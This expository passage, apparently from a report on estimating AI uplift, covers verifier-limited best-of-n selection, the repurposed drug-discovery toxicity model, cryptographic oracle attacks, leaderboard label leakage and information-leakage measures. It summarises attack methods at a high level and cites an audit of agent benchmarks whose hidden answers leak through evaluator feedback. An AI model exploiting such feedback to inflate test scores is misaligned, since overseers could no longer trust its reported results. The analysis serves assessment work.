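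Candidates from different models can share weaknesses too. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B did poorly on largely the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. Mixing answers from both models would have added about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points. Of 500 software faults that 175 AI systems tried to fix, 26 were not fixed by any system. A person who gathers candidates from many sources may likewise gain less coverage than the number of sources suggests.

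These correlations make it risky to use a judge's average error rates from one set of tasks in the formula. When Iyengar tried this on GPQA, the formula predicted that nine judge calls would add 10.0 points with 64 candidates, but the measured gain was 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, which the averages did not reflect. An estimate that used each question's error rates predicted 4.6 points. Anyone estimating uplift on a dangerous task from a model's accuracy as a judge of ordinary exam questions would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

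### Weak programmers and imperfect tests

In programming, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to decide which AI-written programs to accept. They then ran the accepted programs through much larger hidden test suites to find out which ones worked. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

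The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy, however many programs it writes. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on HumanEval, the tests accepted 31 percent of the wrong programs written by GPT-4o but only 1.5 percent of those written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. This finding and the previous one can both hold because the strong model's mistakes are much harder to catch but also rarer. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent. At those two acceptance rates, and if the tests accept every correct program, about 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared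 with 3 percent of the strong model's.

A verifier's false positive rate therefore depends partly on the candidates it checks. A model that easily rejects a beginner's crude errors may accept many of the plausible errors in a list from an expert or another AI.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted but faulty one a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though they treated computing as free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Models tend to solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. With some models, the share of accepted programs that were faulty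 rose much more slowly with further attempts, for reasons they could not identify, and more attempts were worthwhile.

The experiments covered only coding, with tests written by people. The ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but its level must be measured separately for each subject.

### Better verifiers and better candidates

To raise the ceiling, *Critique to Verify* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train better verifiers for mathematics. On five benchmarks, selecting with these verifiers beat majority voting at every number of candidates tested, including sixteen, although training had used eight.

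Verifiers also helped with deep search, in which an AI agent combs through many web pages for an obscure fact. Checking a proposed answer can take much less work than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that, with the same total amount of computing, using some of it on a verifier gave higher accuracy than using it all on searching. The open-weight model GLM-4.5 reached 42 percent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, by choosing the best of eight answers. How much a verifier helped depended on the model and on how it used the extra computing.

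In 2026, Iyengar used the ceiling to build a planning tool that estimates error rates from a small set of tasks with known answers, then chooses how many candidates to generate, from which models, and how much to spend on judging them. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The formula was less reliable for forecasting exact success rates, and it did worse than extending a fitted curve for top-score selection on software repair.

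Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, improved the candidate solutions instead. They had a small model write practice problems related to one hard programming task and train on them before attempting the task. This raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points without a verifier. Three methods that choose among or learn from the model's attempts at the task itself did worse as the verifier became weaker.

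In the formula, self-play raises p, and raising p is the only thing that helps when a verifier accepts everything. But Yoshiyama and colleagues found almost no improvement on tasks that the model had originally solved in 10 percent of attempts or fewer. Voting did slightly better than self-play when the correct solution was already the model's most common one.

Both lines of work raise the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described in 2024, either by reducing false acceptances or by starting from better candidates, but neither removes it. Any conclusion about what selection can add therefore applies only to a particular judge and source of candidates, and it can become outdated when either improves.

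### The toxicity predictor

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to search for new drugs, had software that proposed molecules and gave lower scores to those it predicted would be toxic. When the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about misuse, its researchers altered the software to favour toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

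The predictor had been a safety feature, but its scores were just as useful for finding toxic molecules as for avoiding them, because a score only orders the candidates and the user chooses which end of the list to use. "The thought had never previously struck us", the researchers wrote, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

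The case is weaker evidence about how much such a tool would help someone do harm. Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. The appearance of a known agent suggests that the scores had some validity, but it doesn't show what share of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. That share limits how much a search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules can help. The exercise also had no baseline, such as what a chemist could have found in published literature. And because the software generated its own candidates, the result can't separate the value of the scoring from the value of the generation.

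In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil, a medical and doctoral student, expected practical obstacles to hold back new poisons, at least in the near term. A compound has to be stable, and someone has to obtain the raw materials and manufacture it under regulatory oversight. These obstacles also help explain why AI had not already produced a stream of miracle drugs. Urbina and colleagues were more worried, and King's College London quotes their warning that many companies synthesise chemicals to order, with "few if any checks" on new and extremely toxic ones.

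The two positions are compatible. A molecule with a high score still has to be made, but a reliable score can save a great deal of work when each real test is slow or expensive. The disagreement is mostly about how much the later steps will continue to hold people back.

Some of those steps may become easier, according to a more recent assessment by a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that tools for predicting chemical properties and planning synthesis could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. The group also expects these tools to help the OPCW anticipate new threats. It paid particular attention to automated laboratories, which could reduce the need for hands-on skill. It found that these laboratories are mostly in advanced research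 settings for now but are becoming more widely available, and it recommended that the OPCW monitor them.

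## What repeated questions add: lessons from oracle attacks and leaderboards

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a person can ask many questions. If the answers are always right, each one can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k. Twenty answers are therefore enough to single out one item in a million, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. A person needs fewer questions when each answer carries more information. Someone who divides a million items into ten equal groups, learns which group holds the right one, and repeats the process within that group will find the item in six rounds.

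In a simple guessing game, one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to N, and the other repeatedly asks which half of the remaining range contains it. *Efficient Online Algorithmic Strategies for Several Two-Player Games* (2013) puts the number of questions needed at log₂ N, rounded up. This reaches the yes/no limit, since no strategy can guarantee success with fewer questions if the answers are truthful.

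The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions a player needs to identify a number from one to a million if one answer may be a lie. The answer is 25, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short strategy that achieves it. Twenty-four questions are too few because each number fits 25 sequences of answers, the truthful one and 24 with a single lie. A million numbers would need 25 million sequences, but only 16.8 million (2^24) exist. With 25 questions, they would need 26 million, and 33.6 million exist.

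A less reliable player might answer each question wrongly with probability e, independently of the others. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) collects results showing that about log₂ N / (1 − H(e)) questions are then both necessary and sufficient to find the number with near certainty when N is large. The denominator is the capacity of a single yes/no answer at that error rate. For a million numbers, the formula gives roughly these figures.

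| Share of answers that are right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 99% | 22 |
| 90% | 38 |
| 80% | 72 |
| 60% | 690 |

Random mistakes therefore lengthen the game, but it can still be won. Even a player who answers correctly only 60 percent of the time eventually reveals the number.

### Checking the whole or checking the parts

These figures assume that the questioner can ask about any group of possibilities, but often only narrower questions are available. The bicycle lock with 1,000 codes shows only whether a whole code is right, so an owner who has forgotten the code needs about 500 tries on average. If each wheel clicked when it reached the right digit, thirty tries would always be enough, even though the code would still hold 10 bits of uncertainty. The possibilities for the three wheels would then add (10 + 10 + 10) instead of multiplying (10 × 10 × 10).

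Home wireless routers with Wi-Fi Protected Setup had a weakness like the clicking lock's. The system let a device join a network by submitting an eight-digit PIN. The last digit was a checksum calculated from the other seven, which left about 10 million possible PINs. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) explains that the way a router rejected a PIN revealed whether the first half was correct. An attacker could therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 attempts and then the second half, without its checksum, in at most 1,000, which reduced the maximum from about 10 million attempts to 11,000.

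Many of the routers also allowed unlimited attempts. One manufacturer, Technicolor, reported that its routers locked for five minutes after five failures, and that trying every PIN would still take only about eight days. If the routers had confirmed only whole PINs, the search would have taken about 19 years with the same delay. Technicolor planned to lock its routers after ten failures until the owner reset them. CERT Coordination Center knew of no practical fix at the time and suggested turning the feature off.

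A check can reveal which parts of an answer are correct without naming them. If a combination lock displayed only how many wheels were right, someone could turn one wheel at a time and watch whether the number rose. Scores for partly correct answers can be used in the same way, as can comparisons that show which of two attempts came closer.

Other restrictions make questions less efficient. To find the best of ten recipes, a beginner needs 3.3 bits of information, but if a judge will only compare two recipes at a time, the beginner needs nine comparisons, because each one eliminates only one recipe.

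It can also matter whether questions are adaptive, meaning chosen in light of earlier answers. If the lock's owner may ask only whether the code is higher than some number, they can find it with ten adaptive questions, but would need 999 if they had to write all the questions in advance, one for each gap between neighbouring codes. If the owner may instead ask whether the code is in any group they choose, adaptivity gives no advantage, because ten questions written in advance are enough, one for each binary digit of the code.

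### Cryptographic oracles

In computer security, an oracle is a system whose short answers reveal something about a secret it holds. The best-known oracles were ordinary internet servers that revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format.

RSA is a widely used method of encryption. Under the 1990s standard, a sender padded each message with extra bytes to give it a fixed format before encrypting it. Some servers returned an error message when the decrypted text did not fit the format. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that knowing only whether the server returned this error was enough to recover an encrypted message. The attack typically took about a million (2^20) adaptive questions, though the number varied widely with the details of the software.

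Experts had often treated weaknesses of this type as theoretical because they usually assumed the attacker would need to get chosen messages fully decrypted. Bleichenbacher's attack needed only a yes-or-no answer, which servers were already returning to anyone who sent a query.

A million answers is a lot for a block of 1,024 bits, roughly a thousand per bit. Only about one in 65,000 altered messages passed the format check at random, so most answers were a "no" that carried very little information. Rescorla (2002), in *Preventing the Million Message Attack on Cryptographic Message Syntax*, observes that no human would read so many messages, so the method works only against automated systems. Servers are automated, so the attack's inefficiency gave them little protection.

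Designers responded by making the answers indistinguishable. Rescorla advised that software receiving a badly formatted message should substitute a random key and continue until a later check fails. A bad format then produces the same error as any other fault, after about the same time. The timing matters because an attacker can learn as much from how quickly a message is rejected as from two different error messages. A newer padding format avoided the weakness altogether, but it was incompatible with the old one, so the old one stayed in use.

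The repairs were easy to get wrong or leave out. Two decades later, Böck, Somorovsky and Young tested for Bleichenbacher's weakness across the internet and found that it still affected almost a third of the hundred most popular domains.

Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* reported a related weakness in 2002 in a different family of encryption methods. The system again revealed whether the padding was valid. As with the Wi-Fi PIN, an attacker could use a check that seemed to cover the whole message to recover it in parts, here one byte at a time. Each byte took about 128 answers on average, so a block of eight bytes took about 1,024, although such a block has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion.

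The main repair, which Vaudenay proposed, was to have the receiver check a message's authenticity before its padding instead of after, so that an altered message is rejected regardless of its padding. Several of the more obvious repairs, including encrypting everything twice, did not work. Some protocols already limited the damage by ending the connection at the first padding error.

*Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), a note from the developers of the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, calls it "a bad idea" to have separate error codes for bad padding and failed authentication. The protocol encrypted those codes, but an attacker who could see the server's error log would still learn which error had occurred. In all these cases, the designers had thought of the answer as a routine error report rather than as information about the secret.

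### Leaderboards that gave away the answers

Scores can leak hidden information faster than error messages because each score can carry more bits. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, contestants predict labels that the organisers keep hidden, such as the category of a medical image. A leaderboard shows how well each submission did. This helps contestants improve, but it also reveals something about the hidden labels, because the scores depend on them.

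A single total score can reveal which answers were right. If the four questions on a school quiz are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, a total of 11 can only mean that the first, second and fourth answers were right. If each were worth one point, a total of 3 would not show which answer was wrong. Many Kaggle contests use log-loss, a scoring rule that penalises a prediction more heavily the less confidence it placed in the correct label. Contestants choose the confidence figures, so they can in effect decide how many points each question is worth.

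*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) demonstrated this in a contest on cervical cancer screening. The test set had 512 images in three categories, and contestants could submit five times a day. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels from fewer than 100 scores, without training an image classifier, and tied for a perfect score, ranking 4th of 848 on the leaderboard. The labels held up to 812 bits of information, so each score supplied around 8 bits. With yes/no answers, the same task could have taken 812 submissions or more.

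Whitehill could recover six labels at a time but never seven, because with seven the scores for different combinations of labels were too close together to tell apart at the available precision.

Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that, with unlimited precision, a single score can reveal every label, however many there are. This is possible because a score with no limit on its number of levels can carry unlimited information. Adding random error to the scores does not necessarily prevent the attack. If the error in each score stays within a known bound, one score is still enough in principle, although the computing time roughly doubles with every extra label. At the precision of ordinary computers, the contestant needs several scores.

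Whitehill's perfect score lasted about two weeks. For the final ranking, the organisers added examples that the leaderboard had never scored, and Whitehill fell to 225th. Knowing the 512 labels did not help with classifying new images, so the attack is useful only to someone who needs those particular labels. Whitehill's earlier paper, *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015), had already recommended using fresh test examples, adding noise and limiting the number of submissions.

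The same kind of leakage still occurs in tests of AI systems. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, uses the category "feedback inference" for cases where hidden information can be worked out from an evaluator's responses without reading the hidden data. The audit treats ordinary tuning against visible feedback as misleading only when there is evidence that it inflated the score.

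### How the Ladder limits leakage

Contestants can also learn hidden labels by accident. Each time they keep a change because the score went up, they may be fitting their system to quirks of the test set. The more they do this, the less the score shows about performance on new data.

Adaptive submissions make leaderboard errors much worse. If contestants fix k submissions in advance and the leaderboard uses n labels, the largest error in any score grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If they can adapt to earlier scores, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this difference as exponential in k. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, and ignoring constant factors, the two expressions are about 0.04 and 0.32.

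*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) simulates a contestant who submits random guesses and then combines the ones that happened to score well. The combination scored much better than chance on the 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard, but no better than chance on 8,000 other labels. Only the final submission depended on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can exploit the information those scores leaked.

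Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. If the margin is one percentage point, a contestant can pass it only about a hundred times, however many submissions they make, and every other submission gets the same uninformative reply.

The proof implies that, with that margin, 10,000 submissions can reveal at most about 2,200 bits in total, and 100,000 submissions at most about 2,600. A leaderboard that reported every score to the nearest percentage point could reveal up to 67,000 bits over 10,000 submissions and 670,000 over 100,000. The Ladder's largest error grows only with the cube root of log k. Blum and Hardt also prove that the largest error of any leaderboard must grow at least as fast as √(log(k)/n). They left the gap between the two results open.

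Under the Ladder, contestants no longer learn how each submission did. The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far, so it avoids earlier proofs that no efficient method can accurately answer very many adaptive questions. This limit matters little for a competition. When Blum and Hardt re-ran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, no entry in the top ten moved by more than two places.

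The protection also depends on knowing who is asking. A contestant with several accounts gets a separate ladder for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Ordinary contestants overfit to leaderboards far less than the worst case allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest system is clearly better than their last behave as though the Ladder were already in place. The Kaggle contestants were trying to win by the usual means, whereas the worst-case results describe what a determined questioner could extract.

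### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim asked whether a database could protect people's secrets by giving only approximate totals. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their results using a questioner who knows everything about each person except one secret bit. The questioner can't ask about anyone by name, but can ask how many people with certain characteristics have a secret bit of 1, and every answer is slightly wrong.

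Suppose the database records which of 100 party guests like olives, and every count it gives is off by at most 5. If the questioner asks about every possible group of guests, any list of olive lovers whose counts are all within 5 of the database's answers must be right about at least 80 guests. This is because a list that is wrong about more than 20 guests must make the same kind of mistake about more than 10 of them. Say it leaves out 11 guests who like olives. The true count for that group is 11, so the database's answer is at least 6. The list's count is 0, which is more than 5 away, so the questioner can reject the list.

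In general, if each answer is off by at most a fraction α of the n people, the questioner recovers all but 4αn of the secrets. But this takes 2^n questions, which for 100 guests is about 10^30, far more than anyone could ask.

Dinur and Nissim's second result describes a practical attack. If the errors are well below √n, an attacker can efficiently compute most of the secrets from the answers to a number of random questions proportional to n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so counts with errors well below 100, or 1 percent of the total, are unsafe. Later work showed that efficient reconstruction still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong, and that a slower method works if nearly half are.

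Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent such reconstruction. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much published answers can depend on any one person.

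Preventing reconstruction is not enough to keep secrets safe, however. If a database discarded half its records at random and answered from the rest, no one could recover 75 percent of the secrets, but the answers could still reveal everything about the people whose records remained.

### Where the analogy with language models fails

Routers, servers, leaderboards and databases each hold a fixed secret, and their answers depend on it even when they are noisy. A language model judging a user's material may hold no such secret. Suppose someone secretly writes a number between one and a million on a slip of paper and asks a model twenty questions about it. The model's answers could narrow the range to a single number, but they would carry no information about the number on the slip. However many questions the person asks, the answers can't contain more information about the truth than the model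 has.

When a model knows the answer, it can be a far more efficient oracle than any of these systems. Bleichenbacher's servers could answer only one question, which was poorly suited to extracting the secret, so each answer revealed about a thousandth of a bit. A model takes questions in ordinary language, including ones that split the possibilities in half, and it can reply with a choice or a ranking. A limit of a hundred questions would have stopped Bleichenbacher's method, but it would hardly hinder someone who can halve the possibilities with each question. Researchers have also derived query bounds for language models.

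In most cases, which lie between these extremes, the model knows something but is often wrong. Repeating questions then helps only to the extent that the model's mistakes are independent, as with a panel of judges. The figure of 72 questions for one item in a million assumes independent mistakes, and no number of questions is enough if the mistakes are all in the same direction.

*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies sorting when comparing the same two items again always gives the same result, right or wrong. A sorting method can still make progress by comparing each item with many others, because mistakes about different pairs are independent in this setting. A language model's mistakes may not be independent. If it has wrongly learned that bread needs a cool oven, that error will affect its answers to many differently worded questions. Even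 separate AI judges often make the same mistakes.

A single wrong answer can also ruin a search by halving, because it discards the half that contains the right item. If each of twenty answers is right 95 percent of the time, independently, all twenty are right only 36 percent of the time. Players of Ulam's game recover from wrong answers by asking extra questions. In the security cases, attackers could also tell when they had succeeded, because a correct PIN opened the network and a perfect set of labels got a perfect score. A beginner who has narrowed a list of bread recipes to one still has to bake the loaf to find out whether the answers were right.

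The questioners in all these cases also began with a complete list of possibilities, such as every PIN or every combination of labels. Twenty yes/no answers can single out one recipe in a million only if the questioner can describe a million recipes that include a good one. Most practical problems have no such complete list, and if a person hasn't thought of the right method, more answers can at best show that it is missing from their list.

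Many problems don't split into parts either. Suppose a loaf depends on the amount of yeast, the rising time and the oven temperature, with ten settings for each. If each had one right setting regardless of the others, thirty checks would be enough instead of a thousand, as with the clicking lock. But dough with more yeast needs a shorter rise, so whether two hours is right depends on the amount of yeast. A beginner who adjusts one setting at a time can end up with a mediocre loaf that no single change improves, even though a very different combination would be much better. At the other extreme, a mathematical proof splits almost completely, since a proof checker can report which step fails.

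## Why equal numbers of bits can do unequal harm

The number of bits in an answer doesn't depend on what the answer is about. A reply that settles which of two recipes works carries one bit, and so does a reply that settles which of two people wrote it down. Counting bits also averages over all the answers a model might give, which can hide a rare answer that reveals everything. It also assumes that the questioner has already worked out everything that follows from the facts they have. Computer scientists and economists have developed measures that address each of these problems.

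### Two programs that leak about the same

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, considered an attacker who sees one output of a program and then has one guess at the secret number the program used. Most researchers at the time used mutual information to measure how much a program's output reveals about the secret. Smith described two programs for which this measure is misleading.

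Suppose the secret has 64 binary digits and every value is equally likely. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if the last three digits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints 1. A nine-digit program always prints only the last nine digits. The all-or-nothing program gives the adversary a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret, even though it leaks fewer bits on average (8.17, compared with 9). The nine-digit program leaves 55 digits unknown, so the adversary's guess has one chance in 36 quadrillion of being right.

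The average conceals this because it combines a gain of 64 bits one time in eight with a gain of about 0.2 bits the rest of the time. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information works well in its original field because Shannon's theorem about noisy channels concerns a channel that people use many times, so averages matter. An adversary, however, may see only one output.

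Smith's alternative starts from vulnerability, V, which is the probability that the adversary's best single guess is right. Min-entropy leakage is the number of times an output doubles that probability:

min-entropy leakage = log₂(V after ÷ V before)

Here "V after" is an average over the possible outputs. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the nine-digit program still leaks 9.

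The beginner has ten recipes, one of which works. A model that names the right one 80 percent of the time raises the chance of a correct guess from 10 percent to 80 percent. This eightfold increase is 3 bits of min-entropy leakage, while the mutual information is about 2.0 bits. If the beginner has flour for only one loaf, the uplift ratio U is also 8. When success means one correct guess, min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of U.

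*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out in reply that the comparison between Smith's programs depends on what the adversary already knows. An adversary who knows that the secret does not end in three zeros learns nothing from the all-or-nothing program, which always prints 1 in that case, but still learns something from the other program.

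Smith also saw limits in the new measure. A program that prints all but the last three binary digits of the secret leaks 61 bits too, but it poses a different threat. It always leaves eight possibilities, so an adversary with eight guesses is certain to succeed, while extra guesses hardly help after the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the adversary knows whether it has revealed the secret and can guess only when it has.

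The min-entropy leakage of one answer also gives little idea of what a series of answers will reveal. If an owner has forgotten the code to a bicycle lock with 1,000 possible codes, trying one code doubles the chance of then guessing correctly, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, so it leaks 1 bit. Asking whether the code is above 500 also doubles the chance and leaks 1 bit. After ten tries at single codes the chance is 1.1 percent, but after ten questions that each halve the remaining codes it is 100 percent.

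### Weighing guesses by what they are worth

An adversary may profit from a guess that is only close, or only partly right. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. It uses a gain function, g(w, x), which gives the value to the adversary of choosing w when the truth is x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary picks the choice with the highest expected gain:

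V_g = the largest value, over all choices w, of p(x₁)g(w, x₁) + p(x₂)g(w, x₂) + …

g-leakage = log₂(V_g after ÷ V_g before)

If only an exact guess has any value, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage.

Consider a contest to guess the weight of a pumpkin, which is equally likely to be any whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8. A contestant may ask either whether it weighs more than 4 kg or whether its weight is an odd number. Both answers carry exactly one bit. The contestant's chance of winning depends on the rules:

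| Prize for guessing | No hint | Told whether it is above 4 kg | Told whether it is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weight | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The weight to within 1 kg | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Whether the weight is odd or even | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When a near miss wins, the g-leakage is 1 bit for the hint about 4 kg and about 0.4 bits for the hint about odd numbers. When the prize is for guessing odd or even, the hint about 4 kg leaks nothing and the hint about odd numbers leaks 1 bit.

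To calculate g-leakage, an assessor must know what the user believed beforehand, how often the model gives each answer in each possible situation, and what every choice would be worth in every situation. The rules of the pumpkin contest supply most of this. For a dangerous task, the assessor would need a list of the methods someone might choose, the chance that each works, and the value of each result. Tests on questions with known answers can provide the model's error rates, but beliefs and aims differ between users. Impermissible information leakage, a measure designed for language models, instead measures how much answers raise an adversary's belief in a dangerous correct answer.

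An assessor who knows only the model's error rates can still set an upper limit on g-leakage. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier result, the Miracle Theorem, which proves that an answer's g-leakage, for any prior beliefs and any gain function, is at most the highest min-entropy leakage it can have under any prior beliefs. To find this limit, the assessor finds the highest probability with which the model gives each possible answer in any situation, then adds up these probabilities.

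A yes-or-no verdict that is right 80 percent of the time on good and bad recipes alike can multiply the user's expected gain by at most 1.6 (0.8 + 0.8). A perfect verdict can at most double it, and a perfect choice from ten recipes can multiply it by at most ten. These limits apply to a single answer, and repeated questions raise them.

A ratio can also make a trivial change look serious, a weakness g-leakage shares with U. Alvim and colleagues imagine a table of 1,000 users' passwords, each with 1,024 equally likely values, and a program that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. The chance of guessing the entire table rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, and the chance of guessing a single password, for any user, rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both are increases of 10 bits, but the first is negligible in practice.

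They therefore also measure additive leakage, which is V_g after minus V_g before. In the example, this is practically zero for the whole table and 0.999 for a single password. If the gain function is in money, additive leakage is the adversary's expected profit from the answer, which the adversary can compare with the cost of obtaining it. Additive leakage can mislead too, because it is the same for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 as for a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001, which Alvim and colleagues consider far more significant.

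An answer can leak information about something it doesn't mention. Someone who knows that two sisters always buy the same flour can learn which flour one sister uses by asking about the other. Alvim and colleagues prove that the capacity of the original answer also limits this indirect leakage, whatever connections the adversary knows about.

The adversary's gain can still differ from the harm to others. A burglar who breaks a £500 window to steal £20 gains at most £20, but the owner loses £520. An assessor could make the gain function measure damage instead of profit. But the formula assumes that the adversary makes the most rewarding choice, so the result would describe someone who wants to do as much damage as possible.

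### Answers that follow from known facts

A quiz contestant without a calculator wants to know whether 8,051 is prime. It isn't, because it equals 83 × 97. An ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about arithmetic, so the reply "no" carries zero bits in Shannon's sense, but the contestant still learns something useful from it.

The same problem arises whenever a model uses public facts to judge a user's material. If published facts about yeast and ovens determine which recipe works, the model's verdict gives no Shannon information to someone who knows those facts and can reason perfectly, even if a beginner would need a year to reach the same conclusion. Smith acknowledged that the 2009 definitions ignored limits on computing and called it "valuable (but challenging)" to include those limits.

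In computer security, ignoring limits on computing power is a cautious assumption. An adversary with unlimited computing power could decrypt an encrypted message, so its contents count as already leaked. When we measure how much a model's verdict helps someone, the same assumption understates the help, because a user with unlimited computing power would already perform perfectly without the model.

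Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure called V-information that depends on who receives the answer. Here V stands for the set of prediction methods the observer can use, and has nothing to do with Smith's vulnerability. The observer assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown Y, and the surprise is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the true value. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any method in the set can achieve without a clue, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the clue X. The usable information in the clue is the difference:

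I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the set contains every possible method, V-information equals mutual information.

Suppose half of all recipes work. A master baker can tell from the text whether a recipe works and is right 90 percent of the time, while a beginner can't tell at all. The text then contains 0.53 bits of usable information for the baker and none for the beginner. If the baker reads the recipe and says "yes" or "no", that one word gives the beginner 0.53 bits. Mutual information can't account for this gain because, by the data processing inequality, no calculation on a text can increase its information about anything else. V-information is defined so that calculation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting intercepted messages, which makes the sender's plans far easier to predict, even though an observer with unlimited computing power could have read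 the messages all along.

Measuring uplift requires measuring what a verdict adds to what a person already has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of usable information, which measures the information usable beyond some other variable. In the recipe example, that variable is the text, and the baker's verdict adds 0.53 bits for the beginner and nothing for the baker.

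These figures are averages over many recipes, and a single verdict can leave a beginner worse informed. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for individual cases, which can be negative. A beginner who trusts the baker's verdicts at 90 percent gains 0.85 bits from each correct one. A wrong "yes" lowers the probability the beginner assigns to the truth from 50 percent to 10 percent, a loss of 2.3 bits.

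Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate V-information reliably from examples if the set of methods is not too complex. This suits machine learning, where the set might be every linear formula or every neural network of a certain design. The methods available to a novice with a search engine are much harder to specify, and they change as the novice learns. V-information is also still a number of bits, so an assessor can learn from it whether a person can use an answer, but not what the answer is for.

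*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent theory that divides the information in a dataset into the part a limited observer can learn and the part that looks random to the observer. Of all the programs that can predict the data within a fixed computing time, the paper selects the one with the smallest sum of program length and average remaining surprise. The length of that program is the epiplexity, the structure the observer can extract, and the average remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy.

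Time-bounded entropy can be far larger than Shannon entropy. For example, a program might stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking binary digits. The digits have only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the key determines them all. But if the program is secure, they have close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy for an observer with limited time and no key, who can find almost no structure to learn.

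Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict patterns produced by three simple rules, each of which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. The models quickly mastered one pattern, made no progress on another, and kept improving on the third with more computing. In another experiment, the researchers put the final position of a chess game before its moves. This order made the data harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from it.

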